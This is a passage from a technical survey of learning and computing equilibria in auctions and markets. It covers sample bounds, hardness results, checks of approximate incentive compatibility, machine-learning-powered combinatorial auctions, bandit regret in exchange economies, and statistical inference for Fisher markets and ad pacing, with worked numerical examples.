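Having enough samples does not make the equilibrium easy to compute. In 2020 Fu and Lin relied on another group's algorithm for auctions with finitely many possible values to conclude that an approximate equilibrium could be found in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. In a later paper they say only that this would follow if such an algorithm exists. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the complexity of the basic case, with independent private values, as "wide open".

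One way around the difficulty is to use a Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and recommends one to each bidder, and no bidder expects to gain by ignoring the advice. Every Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a special case, and correlated equilibria are easier to compute. Fu and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions*, prove that about n/ε² samples are also enough for correlated equilibria. The proof works because the mediator gives advice without knowing anyone's value, so bidders learn nothing about their rivals' values from it, and because the recommended strategies are monotone except for bidders who have no chance of winning. Fu and Lin suggest that coordination between bidders, which economists usually study as collusion against the seller, could also benefit sellers, for example by stabilising online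 advertising markets, where platforms already bid on behalf of many advertisers.

These sample bounds require independent values. If values are correlated, as when several bidders rely on the same market news, computing an equilibrium is provably hard. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that when values and bids come from finite lists, it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium without randomised bids exists. An equilibrium with randomised bids always exists, but Chen and colleagues proved that finding one, even approximately, is PPAD-complete, even when the only possible bids are 0, 1/5 and 2/5.

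Their proof turns a circuit that adds numbers and subtracts them from 1 into an auction. A bidder's probability of making the higher of two bids represents a number in the circuit, and groups of at most four competing bidders force one probability to equal the sum of two others, or 1 minus another. The main obstacle is that competing bidders affect each other, whereas a circuit passes numbers only forwards. Chen and colleagues solve this with a group of auctions that makes one bidder copy another's probability without changing what is best for the bidder being copied.

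The input to the hard problem is a list of value profiles with their probabilities, and m sampled profiles form such a list. A learner with plenty of samples of correlated values could therefore still be unable to compute an equilibrium for those samples. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also obtain positive results when there are few enough possible bids for an algorithm to enumerate the options, and when the possible bids are so finely spaced that the economic theory of continuous bids applies.

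### How far an auction is from truthful

Sometimes the aim is to measure how much bidders can gain by not bidding their true values, rather than to find the equilibrium. An advertising exchange might want to know this before switching to first-price auctions, as several did around 2018. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, call an auction γ-incentive compatible if no bidder can raise their expected surplus by more than γ by misreporting their value when everyone else bids truthfully.

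Suppose Ann and Ben have uniform values between 0 and 1, and Ben bids his true value in a first-price auction. If Ann has value v and bids b, she wins with probability b, so her expected surplus is b(v − b), which is at most v²/4. Bidding truthfully gives her no surplus, so the most she can gain by bidding differently is ¼, when her value is 1. The first-price auction is therefore ¼-incentive compatible in this example.

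When the distribution is unknown, the learner can estimate the gain by averaging over sampled rival values and trying many combinations of true value and bid. The sampling error is small because the rivals' behaviour is fixed and only the bidder's own value and bid vary. The pseudo-dimension is therefore exactly 2, compared with a bound of order n ln n when all monotone strategies are allowed.

The harder part is that the learner can try only finitely many bids, while surplus jumps whenever a bid passes the highest rival value. Suppose Ann has value 1 and the learner tries bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the sampled rival values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best of these bids is 0.5, which beats two of the four samples for an average surplus of 0.25. A bid just above 0.4 would beat the same two samples and give almost 0.3. If the four rival values instead all lie between 0.775 and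 0.85, a bid just above 0.85 gives almost 0.15, but none of the five bids gives more than 0.

The remedy is to show that the jumps are usually spread out, a property called dispersion. If the probability density of each bidder's value never exceeds κ, then with m samples, any interval of width about 1/(κ√m) contains at most about n√m jumps, ignoring logarithms. Checking only the points on a grid with this spacing therefore adds little error. The table gives the resulting bounds on the error in γ, ignoring constants and logarithms.

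| Auction | Error in the estimated gain |
|---|---|
| First-price, one good | (n + 1/κ)/√m |
| Generalised second-price, used to sell advertising slots next to search results | (n^(3/2) + 1/κ)/√m |
| Discriminatory or uniform-price, q copies of one good | (nq² + 1/κ)/√m |
| First-price, bids on all bundles of k goods | ((n + 1)^(2k) · √k + 1/κ)/√m |

The bound is much worse when the goods differ, because the winners can change wherever two of the (n + 1)^k possible assignments tie. With two bidders and three goods, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible surplus, only after about 1.6 million samples. With ten goods, it takes more than 10²⁰ samples.

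### Checking a proposed equilibrium

Auction equilibria are hard to compute, so researchers often use numerical methods, such as training neural networks to bid against each other. These methods produce plausible strategies but don't guarantee that the strategies are close to an equilibrium. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) adapts the method of Balcan and colleagues to check such strategies. It uses samples of rivals' bids, rather than their values, to estimate how much a bidder could gain by departing from the proposed strategy. Earlier methods either found only a lower limit on this gain, which cannot certify an equilibrium, or ignored sampling error.

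Dispersion now has to hold for bids. Suppose Ben bids 0.3 whenever his value is between 0.5 and 0.7. If values are uniform, he bids exactly 0.3 a fifth of the time, so Ann's chance of winning jumps by 20 percentage points as her bid passes 0.3. A grid could easily miss the gain from bidding just above that level. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore require strategies in which the bid changes neither too quickly nor too slowly as the value rises. Many known equilibria satisfy this condition, but the method does not cover bidders who bid the same amount over a range of values, as they may when they have budgets or face a minimum price.

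For a single good, the error from sampling alone is at most

4√((2d/m) · ln(em/d)) + 2√((2/m) · ln(2n/δ)),

where d = 2 is the pseudo-dimension. To check that Ann and Ben are in equilibrium when each bids half their value, with δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.31 for 10,000 samples and 0.036 for a million. Since neither can expect a surplus above 0.5, the first figure certifies very little.

A simpler calculation does better here. A bidder with value v who bids b has an expected surplus of (v − b) times the probability that the highest rival bid is below b. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far the distribution of a sample can be from the true one, puts all of these probabilities within 0.015 of their estimates after 10,000 samples, so the estimated gain is within 0.03 of the true gain. This calculation doesn't work with several goods, because the rivals' behaviour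 no longer reduces to a single number, the highest bid.

The guarantee applies to strategies chosen before the samples are drawn. If a program has tuned its strategies on a set of samples, the analyst needs fresh samples to check those strategies. Fu and Lin's bound covers all monotone strategies at once, so it doesn't require fresh samples, but it needs about n times as many samples.

For bids on bundles, the method is also sensitive to how much bidders shade. With k goods, the required grid becomes finer by a factor of L^(2^(k+1)), where L measures how strongly the strategies compress values into bids. If everyone bids half their value, L is 2, and for three goods the factor is 65,536. This seems more than necessary when each bid depends only on the value of the same bundle, because the dispersion argument of Balcan and colleagues requires only a bounded joint density for two bids at a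 time. Halving two bids raises that density by a factor of 4.

Pieroth and Sandholm also treat values that depend on each other, such as those of oil companies that each have a private survey of the same field. Ann can then infer something about Ben's survey from her own, so the distribution of his bids depends on her result. The samples almost never contain the same result twice, so the learner has only one sample from each distribution. It therefore divides Ann's possible results into groups and treats all samples in a group as if they came from one distribution. This adds an error that depends on the total variation distance within the group, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two of the group's distributions assign to the same event.

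Narrower groups reduce this error but contain fewer samples. With a million samples and 100 equal groups, each group has 10,000. The guarantee is also weaker than for independent values, because it limits only the average gain over all the results a bidder might see. If Ann could gain 0.5 after one result in a hundred and nothing otherwise, her average gain would be 0.005.

The original paper by Balcan and colleagues also claimed this kind of average guarantee for correlated values. They retracted the claim after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that the argument did not cover bidders whose misreports depend on their value.

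## Learning while the market runs, 2018 onwards

An auctioneer who can still question the bidders can choose each question based on the answers so far. The auction that Lahaie and Parkes designed in 2004 does this, but it saves questions only if the bidders' valuations have a short description. Since 2018 researchers have instead used statistical models, which produce an estimate for any valuation, and have ended the auction after a fixed number of questions, whether or not it has found the best assignment.

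### Asking about the model's best assignment

Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, extend a design they first published in 2018. The auctioneer begins by asking each bidder for the values of a few random bundles. Each round then has four steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each bidder's reported values, which gives an estimate for every bundle.
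2. Find the assignment with the highest total value according to the models.
3. Ask each bidder for the value of the bundle they would get. If a bidder has already valued that bundle, find the best assignment that gives them a new one and ask about that.
4. Repeat the first three steps with each bidder left out in turn, because the payments depend on what the others could get without that bidder.

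The auctioneer uses the models only to choose which questions to ask. After the last question, the auctioneer picks the best assignment using only the reported values and charges Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments based on the same reports.

The following example is adapted from the paper. Two rooms are for sale. Ann needs only one and values the large room at 20 and the small one at 11. Ben values each room at 10 and the pair at 20. The random questions cover Ann's value for the small room and Ben's value for the pair. An additive model fitted to these answers puts Ann's values at 0 for the large room and 11 for the small one, and Ben's at 10 for each. Under these models, the best assignment gives Ann the small room and Ben the large one, for a total value of 21.

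The auctioneer therefore asks Ben about the large room. Ann has already valued the small one, so the auctioneer looks for the best assignment that gives her something she hasn't valued yet. The total predicted by the models is 11 if she gets both rooms and 10 if she gets only the large one, so the auctioneer asks her about both, and she answers 20. If the auction ends here, Ann gets the small room and Ben the large one. The opposite assignment is worth 30, so the auction has achieved 70% of the possible value.

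A bound on this loss follows from the models' errors. Let a* be the best assignment, â the best assignment for the models, and V the total true value. Suppose the models are wrong by at most e₁ on each bundle in â and at most e₂ on each bundle in a*. With n bidders, the models overrate â by at most ne₁ in total and underrate a* by at most ne₂. Since they rate â at least as highly as a*,

1 − V(â)/V(a*) ≤ n(e₁ + e₂)/V(a*).

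The auctioneer asks about the bundles in â, so if the bidders answer truthfully, the final assignment is at least as good as â. This is true for the models in every round.

If both errors equal ε, the loss in total value is at most 2εn, the same as in markets with noisy valuations, but here the models need to be accurate on only two assignments instead of on every bundle. However, nobody knows a* in advance, and the theorem does not bound the number of questions needed to make the errors small, so it is not a PAC bound. The bound on the loss can also be very loose. In the example, the models are exactly right about â but put Ann's value for the large room 20 too low, so the bound is 2 × 20/30, or 133%.

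The evidence that the auction works well therefore comes from simulations. Brero and colleagues tried four types of model. The best one gives a weight to every good and every pair of goods. Two others were more flexible and predicted values slightly better, but finding the best assignment with them took too long. In the global synergy model of spectrum auctions, the auction reached 100% of the best total value with 100 questions per bidder. In a larger simulation with 10 bidders and 98 licences, based on Canada's 2014 auction, it reached 96.4% with 500 questions, compared with 94.2% for the format Canada used.

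Bidders can sometimes gain by misreporting a value to steer the auctioneer's questions. Brero and colleagues reduce this incentive by letting bidders volunteer some values at the start. If Ann volunteers her value of 20 for the large room, the models lead the auctioneer to ask Ben about the small one. Ann then gets the large room for 10, and her surplus rises from 1 to 10. Brero and colleagues also simulated several ways of misreporting and found none that benefited the bidder. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but only by assuming that no bidder's answers affect what the others could get without that bidder, and that the auction finds the best assignment when everyone is honest.

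### Learning from the bundles that bidders choose

Real spectrum auctions rely more on demand queries than on value queries, because working out the value of an arbitrary bundle takes a lot of effort. In a combinatorial clock auction, the format Canada used, the auctioneer quotes a price for each good and every bidder names their preferred bundle. The auctioneer then raises the price of every good for which demand exceeds supply, often by 5%, and repeats the process until there are no such goods. Bidders can then submit values for extra bundles. Auctions in this format sold about $20 billion of spectrum between 2012 and 2014.

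*Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) keeps this format but uses a model to set the prices. It fits each bidder with a neural network in which adding a good never lowers a bundle's estimated value. For each past round, the training program finds the bundle with the highest estimated surplus at that round's prices. If the bidder chose a different one, the program adjusts the network to shrink the difference in estimated surplus between the two. Once no differences remain, the network is consistent with all the bidder's choices. Its estimated values may still all be too high or too low, because adding the same amount to every bundle's value changes no choice.

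To set the next prices p, the auctioneer minimises

W(p) = (sum of all prices) + (sum of every bidder's largest surplus at those prices),

using the networks' estimates. W(p) is never below the best total value, and the two are equal exactly when p gives an equilibrium. Each bidder's largest surplus is a maximum of functions that are linear in the prices, so W is convex, which means that a search that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a false minimum. Moving downhill amounts to raising the price of goods with too much estimated demand and lowering the price of goods with too little.

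When no equilibrium exists, the minimum of W stays above the best total value. In the earlier example with two plots of land, Ann values the pair at 3 and a single plot at nothing, while Ben values either plot, or both, at 2. W is lowest when each plot costs 1.5. The prices add up to 3, Ann's surplus is 0 and Ben's is 0.5, so W is 3.5, but the best assignment is worth 3.

In simulations with at most 100 rounds, auctions with learned prices achieved 98.2% of the best total value in the global synergy model, compared with 90.4% for the usual clock auction. They reached an equilibrium in 56% of cases, compared with 3% for the clock auction. In the local synergy model, auctions with learned prices achieved 91.6% of the best total value and the clock auction achieved 82.6%. The gain was much smaller in the simulation with 98 licences, at 93.0% against 92.4%. Neither method reached an equilibrium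 there because none existed with a separate price for each licence.

### Combining the two types of question

Demand queries alone can miss the best assignment, no matter how many the auctioneer asks. Suppose two identical licences are for sale at the same price. Ann values one at 49 and both at 100, while Ben needs only one and values it at 100. The best assignment gives them one each, for a total value of 149. But Ann never asks for just one licence, because she prefers two to one at prices below 51 and none to one at prices above 49. The auctioneer learns only about Ann's value for both licences and Ben's value for one, and can achieve a total of only 100. Asking Ann for her value for one licence would let the auctioneer find the best assignment.

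Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, prove that in some auctions no number of demand queries can achieve much more than 50% of the best total value, even if bidders also report their exact values for every bundle they asked for. Their auction uses 40 demand queries and then up to 60 value queries chosen as in Brero and colleagues' design. On bundles that a bidder would choose at some prices, a network trained on 40 demand answers and 20 value answers had less than half the average error of one trained on 60 answers of either type alone.

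Demand queries come first because random value queries at the start mostly concern bundles that nobody would choose. Reversing the order lowered total value by up to 5 percentage points. A demand answer shows only that a bundle is worth at least its price, so after the switch to value queries, one bidder's exact value can outweigh another's much larger but underestimated value. In the first value query, the auctioneer therefore asks every bidder to value the bundle they would get if the auction stopped at that point. Without this step, total value fell by 7.3 percentage points in the simulation with 98 licences, and the auctioneer needed 20 more value queries to recover the loss.

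The table shows the average percentage of the best total value that each method lost after 100 queries per bidder.

| Simulated market | Usual clock auction | Learned prices, demand queries only | Learned models, value queries only | 40 demand and 60 value queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy, 18 licences | 9.60 | 1.77 | Not reported | 0.00 |
| Local synergy, 18 licences | 17.44 | 8.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
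| Single region, three types of licence | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Based on Canada's 2014 auction, 98 licences | 7.53 | 6.94 | 7.77 | 4.81 |

In every market, the combined method needed at most 74 queries to beat the final results of the other two learned methods. All these simulations assume that bidders answer truthfully and can always identify their best bundle. The second assumption is doubtful, since Brero and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which bidders considered only a few bundles and total value fell by 4% to 11%.

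### Prices that are worth asking about

Each round of an auction takes up bidders' time. Canada's 2014 auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Bayesian Learning* (2018) shortened auctions by keeping a probability distribution over bidders' values and updating it after each answer. It chooses the next prices based only on how close they are likely to come to clearing the market in that round. Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026) show in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can be shortsighted.

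In their example, two bidders want the same good. Their values are 2 and 1 with probability 25%, 4 and 3 with probability 35%, or 6 and 5 with probability 40%. A price clears the market if it falls between the two values. A price of 5 is the most likely to work in the first round, but if it fails, neither bidder wants the good, so the auctioneer cannot tell which of the other two cases applies. Trying 5, then 3, then 1 takes 1.85 rounds on average. A first price of 3.5 works only 35% of the time, but when it fails, the auctioneer can tell which case applies from the number of bidders who still want the good. The second price then always works, so the average is 1.65 rounds.

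The shortsighted rule can take arbitrarily many times more rounds than a rule that halves the possibilities. Paul Tosta and colleagues construct auctions with N possible pairs of values in which the shortsighted rule takes (N + 2)/3 rounds on average, while the halving rule needs at most about log₂(N + 1). With 100 possible pairs, the shortsighted rule takes 34 rounds on average and the halving rule takes at most 7.

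They train a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose prices that shorten the whole auction. The network learned the better opening in the three-case example. In larger simulations, with 10 single-minded bidders and 12 goods, it cleared between 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points fewer auctions than the Bayesian method and took more rounds in three of four types of market, but its price calculations were 300 to 900 times faster. In this setup, the auctioneer knows in advance which bundle each bidder wants, which is rarely true in a spectrum auction.

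Similar methods have spread to other markets. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) studies households that both produce and use electricity. It estimates their preferences from the packages they choose and uses the estimates to improve the next prices. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* points out an added risk in trading between large investors, where answering a question may reveal a trader's plans or beliefs about future prices before the trade takes place.

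### Regret in a repeated market

Questioning bidders in an auction takes time, but the goods change hands only once. In a repeated market, the learner's early mistakes affect real allocations. Regret measures the loss from such mistakes. For a single decision-maker, it is the total reward from the best fixed action in hindsight minus the total reward the learner received. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the action it took (*Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, 2026).

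*Learning Competitive Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Bandit Feedback* (Guo, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2021) gives two new definitions of regret, which are needed because an equilibrium does not maximise a single reward. In the paper's setting, a manager repeatedly divides k computing resources, such as processors and memory, among n users. Each user contributes some of the resources and has a budget equal to the value of that contribution at the current prices. Users cannot describe their utility in advance, but after each round they report a noisy measure of how well their programs ran.

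The equilibrium loss of a round is the total amount by which users fall short of the best they could have afforded. If user i receives the bundle xᵢ, the loss is

Σᵢ max(0, (highest utility i can afford) − uᵢ(xᵢ)).

The second loss ignores prices, since a manager may use them only as a step in the calculation. It is the larger of two shortfalls. One is the total amount by which users are worse off than if they had kept their own contributions. The other is the smallest total amount by which users fall short of a Pareto-efficient allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

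Suppose Ann and Ben each contribute half the processors and half the memory. Ann's utility is 0.8 times her share of the processors plus 0.2 times her share of the memory, and Ben's weights are the reverse. In equilibrium, Ann gets all the processors and Ben all the memory, and each has a utility of 0.8. If they keep their contributions, each gets 0.5, so the equilibrium loss at equal prices is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Nobody is worse off than before, but their total utility falls 0.375 short of the nearest efficient allocation, which gives Ann all the processors and 37.5% of the memory. That allocation raises Ann's utility to 0.875 and leaves Ben's at 0.5. Giving everything to Ann is also efficient, but it leaves Ben 0.5 worse off than if he had kept his contribution. An allocation has no loss only if it is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than if they had kept their contribution.

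The manager knows the general form of the utility functions but not each user's k weights. After an initial phase that gives every resource to every user in turn, each round works as follows:

1. Estimate each user's weights from all their past reports.
2. Draw random weights from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with less spread where the manager has more data.
3. Compute an equilibrium for the random weights and allocate the resources accordingly.
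4. Collect the users' reports.

The randomness makes the manager try allocations that might be better than the current estimates suggest. Guo and colleagues found that a common alternative in bandit problems, adding a bonus to uncertain options, does not work here because an equilibrium may not exist when the utility function includes such a bonus.

With a long enough initial phase, both total losses over T rounds are at most of order

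nk√T,

ignoring logarithms. This is a regret bound, so it counts the cost of all the manager's mistakes along the way, whereas a PAC bound concerns only the final outcome. The average loss per round falls in proportion to 1/√T. With 20 users and 5 resources, an average loss of 0.1 per user takes on the order of 2,500 rounds, times an unspecified constant. The initial phase that gives this bound takes k² · max(n, k) rounds, or 500 in this case, and in each of them every resource goes entirely to one user. A shorter phase weakens the bound.

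In simulations with 5 users, 3 resources and 2,000 rounds, the total equilibrium loss grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as the theory predicts. Guo and colleagues had no earlier method to compare with. They also assumed that users report honestly, although a user could try to get more resources by misreporting.

*Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies regret for posted prices in a simpler market with one buyer and one seller.

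### Why divisible goods are easier

The manager's goods are divisible, and with divisible goods an equilibrium always exists for the utilities that Guo and colleagues consider. In the example of the two plots, suppose Ann can build on half of each plot for half the value, and Ben is as happy with two half-gardens as with a whole one. If they share both plots equally, Ann gets 1.5 and Ben gets 2. The total of 3.5 equals the minimum of W, and prices of 1.5 per plot now give an equilibrium.

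In a budget market with divisible goods and linear utilities, the equilibrium solves a single convex problem, which Eisenberg and Gale found in 1959. It maximises Σᵢ bᵢ ln uᵢ, where bᵢ is buyer i's budget and uᵢ their utility, subject to the supply of each good. The same problem has an equivalent form with just one unknown number βᵢ per buyer, which is the amount the buyer pays per unit of utility. The equilibrium values of these numbers minimise

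H(β) = (average over items of maxᵢ βᵢvᵢ) − Σᵢ bᵢ ln βᵢ,

where vᵢ is buyer i's value for an item. Each buyer bids βᵢvᵢ for every item, the highest bidder gets it, and the price equals the winning bid. So n numbers are enough to set the prices of any number of items.

*Statistical Inference for Fisher Market Equilibrium* (Liao, Gao and Kroer, 2022) uses this form to estimate the equilibrium of a large market from a random sample of t items. The buyers stay the same and the items vary, as when a website shows advertisements to a stream of visitors. The sampled market has the same H, except that the average covers only the sampled items, and this average is close to the true one when t is large. The logarithms make H curve upwards around its minimum, so a small error in H causes only a small error in β. With indivisible goods, however, a tiny change in a value can switch a good from one buyer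 to another or leave the market with no equilibrium.

Their finite-sample theorem is a PAC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated β gives a value of H within ε of the minimum after a number of items of order

((n² + v̄²)/(bε)) · (n ln((n + v̄)/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

where v̄ is the largest value for any item, b is the smallest budget, and ε is small. Budgets add up to 1 and each buyer's average value is 1. The number grows with 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε², because of the curvature. The dependence on the number of buyers is much worse. If ten buyers have equal budgets, estimating β to within 0.1 takes on the order of ten million items.

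### Confidence intervals from prices

Liao and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, which are accurate in the limit of many items and are usually much tighter than PAC bounds. They estimate Nash social welfare, Σᵢ bᵢ ln uᵢ, which rewards balanced utilities more than a simple sum does. For a 95% interval, the margin of error is

1.96 · √((average squared price − 1)/t),

when prices average 1. The calculation needs no information about the buyers' values beyond their equilibrium utilities.

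Suppose Ann sells running shoes, Ben sells cookware, and half of a website's visitors are runners and half are cooks. Ann values showing an advertisement to a runner at 1.5 and to a cook at 0.5, and Ben's values are the reverse. Their budgets are 0.6 and 0.4 cents per visitor. In the long-run equilibrium, Ann buys all the runners at 1.2 cents each and Ben buys all the cooks at 0.8 cents. Each gets an average utility of 0.75 per visitor.

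Suppose the site observes 10,000 visitors, of whom 5,050 are runners. The prices are 1.188 and 0.808 cents, and the average utilities are 0.7575 for Ann and 0.7425 for Ben. Nash social welfare is −0.2857 with a margin of 0.0037. The interval runs from about −0.2895 to −0.2820 and contains the long-run figure, ln 0.75 = −0.2877. The site did not have to solve an optimisation problem, because the buyers had already reached equilibrium.

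To build intervals for individual utilities and for β, Liao and colleagues also need H to be smooth at its minimum. Smoothness can fail if too many items are close to a tie between two buyers.

### Budget pacing and experiments in advertising

Advertising platforms use a similar system called pacing. An advertiser states a budget and a value for each type of visitor, and the platform multiplies all of that advertiser's bids by a number between 0 and 1 so that the budget lasts. In a pacing equilibrium for first-price auctions, each advertiser either spends their whole budget or has a multiplier of 1. There is always exactly one such equilibrium, and solving a variant of the Eisenberg–Gale problem finds it. For second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, finding a pacing equilibrium is computationally hard.

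Unlike buyers in a budget market, advertisers value leftover money, so a platform's revenue is uncertain. In 2022 Liao and colleagues proved that revenue in the observed market approaches its long-run level, with an error proportional to 1/√t up to logarithmic factors. They had no confidence interval for it because some multipliers are exactly 1 in the long run. Sampling error can push the estimates of these multipliers below 1 but not above, so the errors do not follow the usual bell curve. Liao and Kroer (2024) solve this problem under suitable conditions in *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing in Fisher Markets and Paced Auctions*, and also show how to predict the multipliers in a future market, such as next week's. Because both weeks vary at random, the intervals are √2 times as wide as those for the long-run market.

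The theory also improves experiments. Suppose a platform tests a new advertisement format on half its visitors, and the format makes those visitors more valuable to advertisers. Advertisers with limited budgets move money from the other half to the test half. Prices rise in the test half and fall in the other, so the format appears to raise revenue even if total spending has not changed. Comparing visitors as if they were independent is therefore misleading.

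Liao and Kroer analyse a design that splits each advertiser's budget between two separate markets and assigns visitors to them at random. Each market reaches its own equilibrium, and they derive a confidence interval for the difference between the two. They checked the intervals on synthetic data and on simulations based partly on real data.

This approach assumes that buyers care only about what they receive themselves. *On Stability and Learning of Competitive Equilibrium in Generalized Fisher Market Models* (2025) lets a buyer's utility also depend on what competitors receive. It replaces the convex problem with a variational inequality, a more general type of equilibrium condition, and gives two algorithms that let buyers reach an equilibrium without a central manager.
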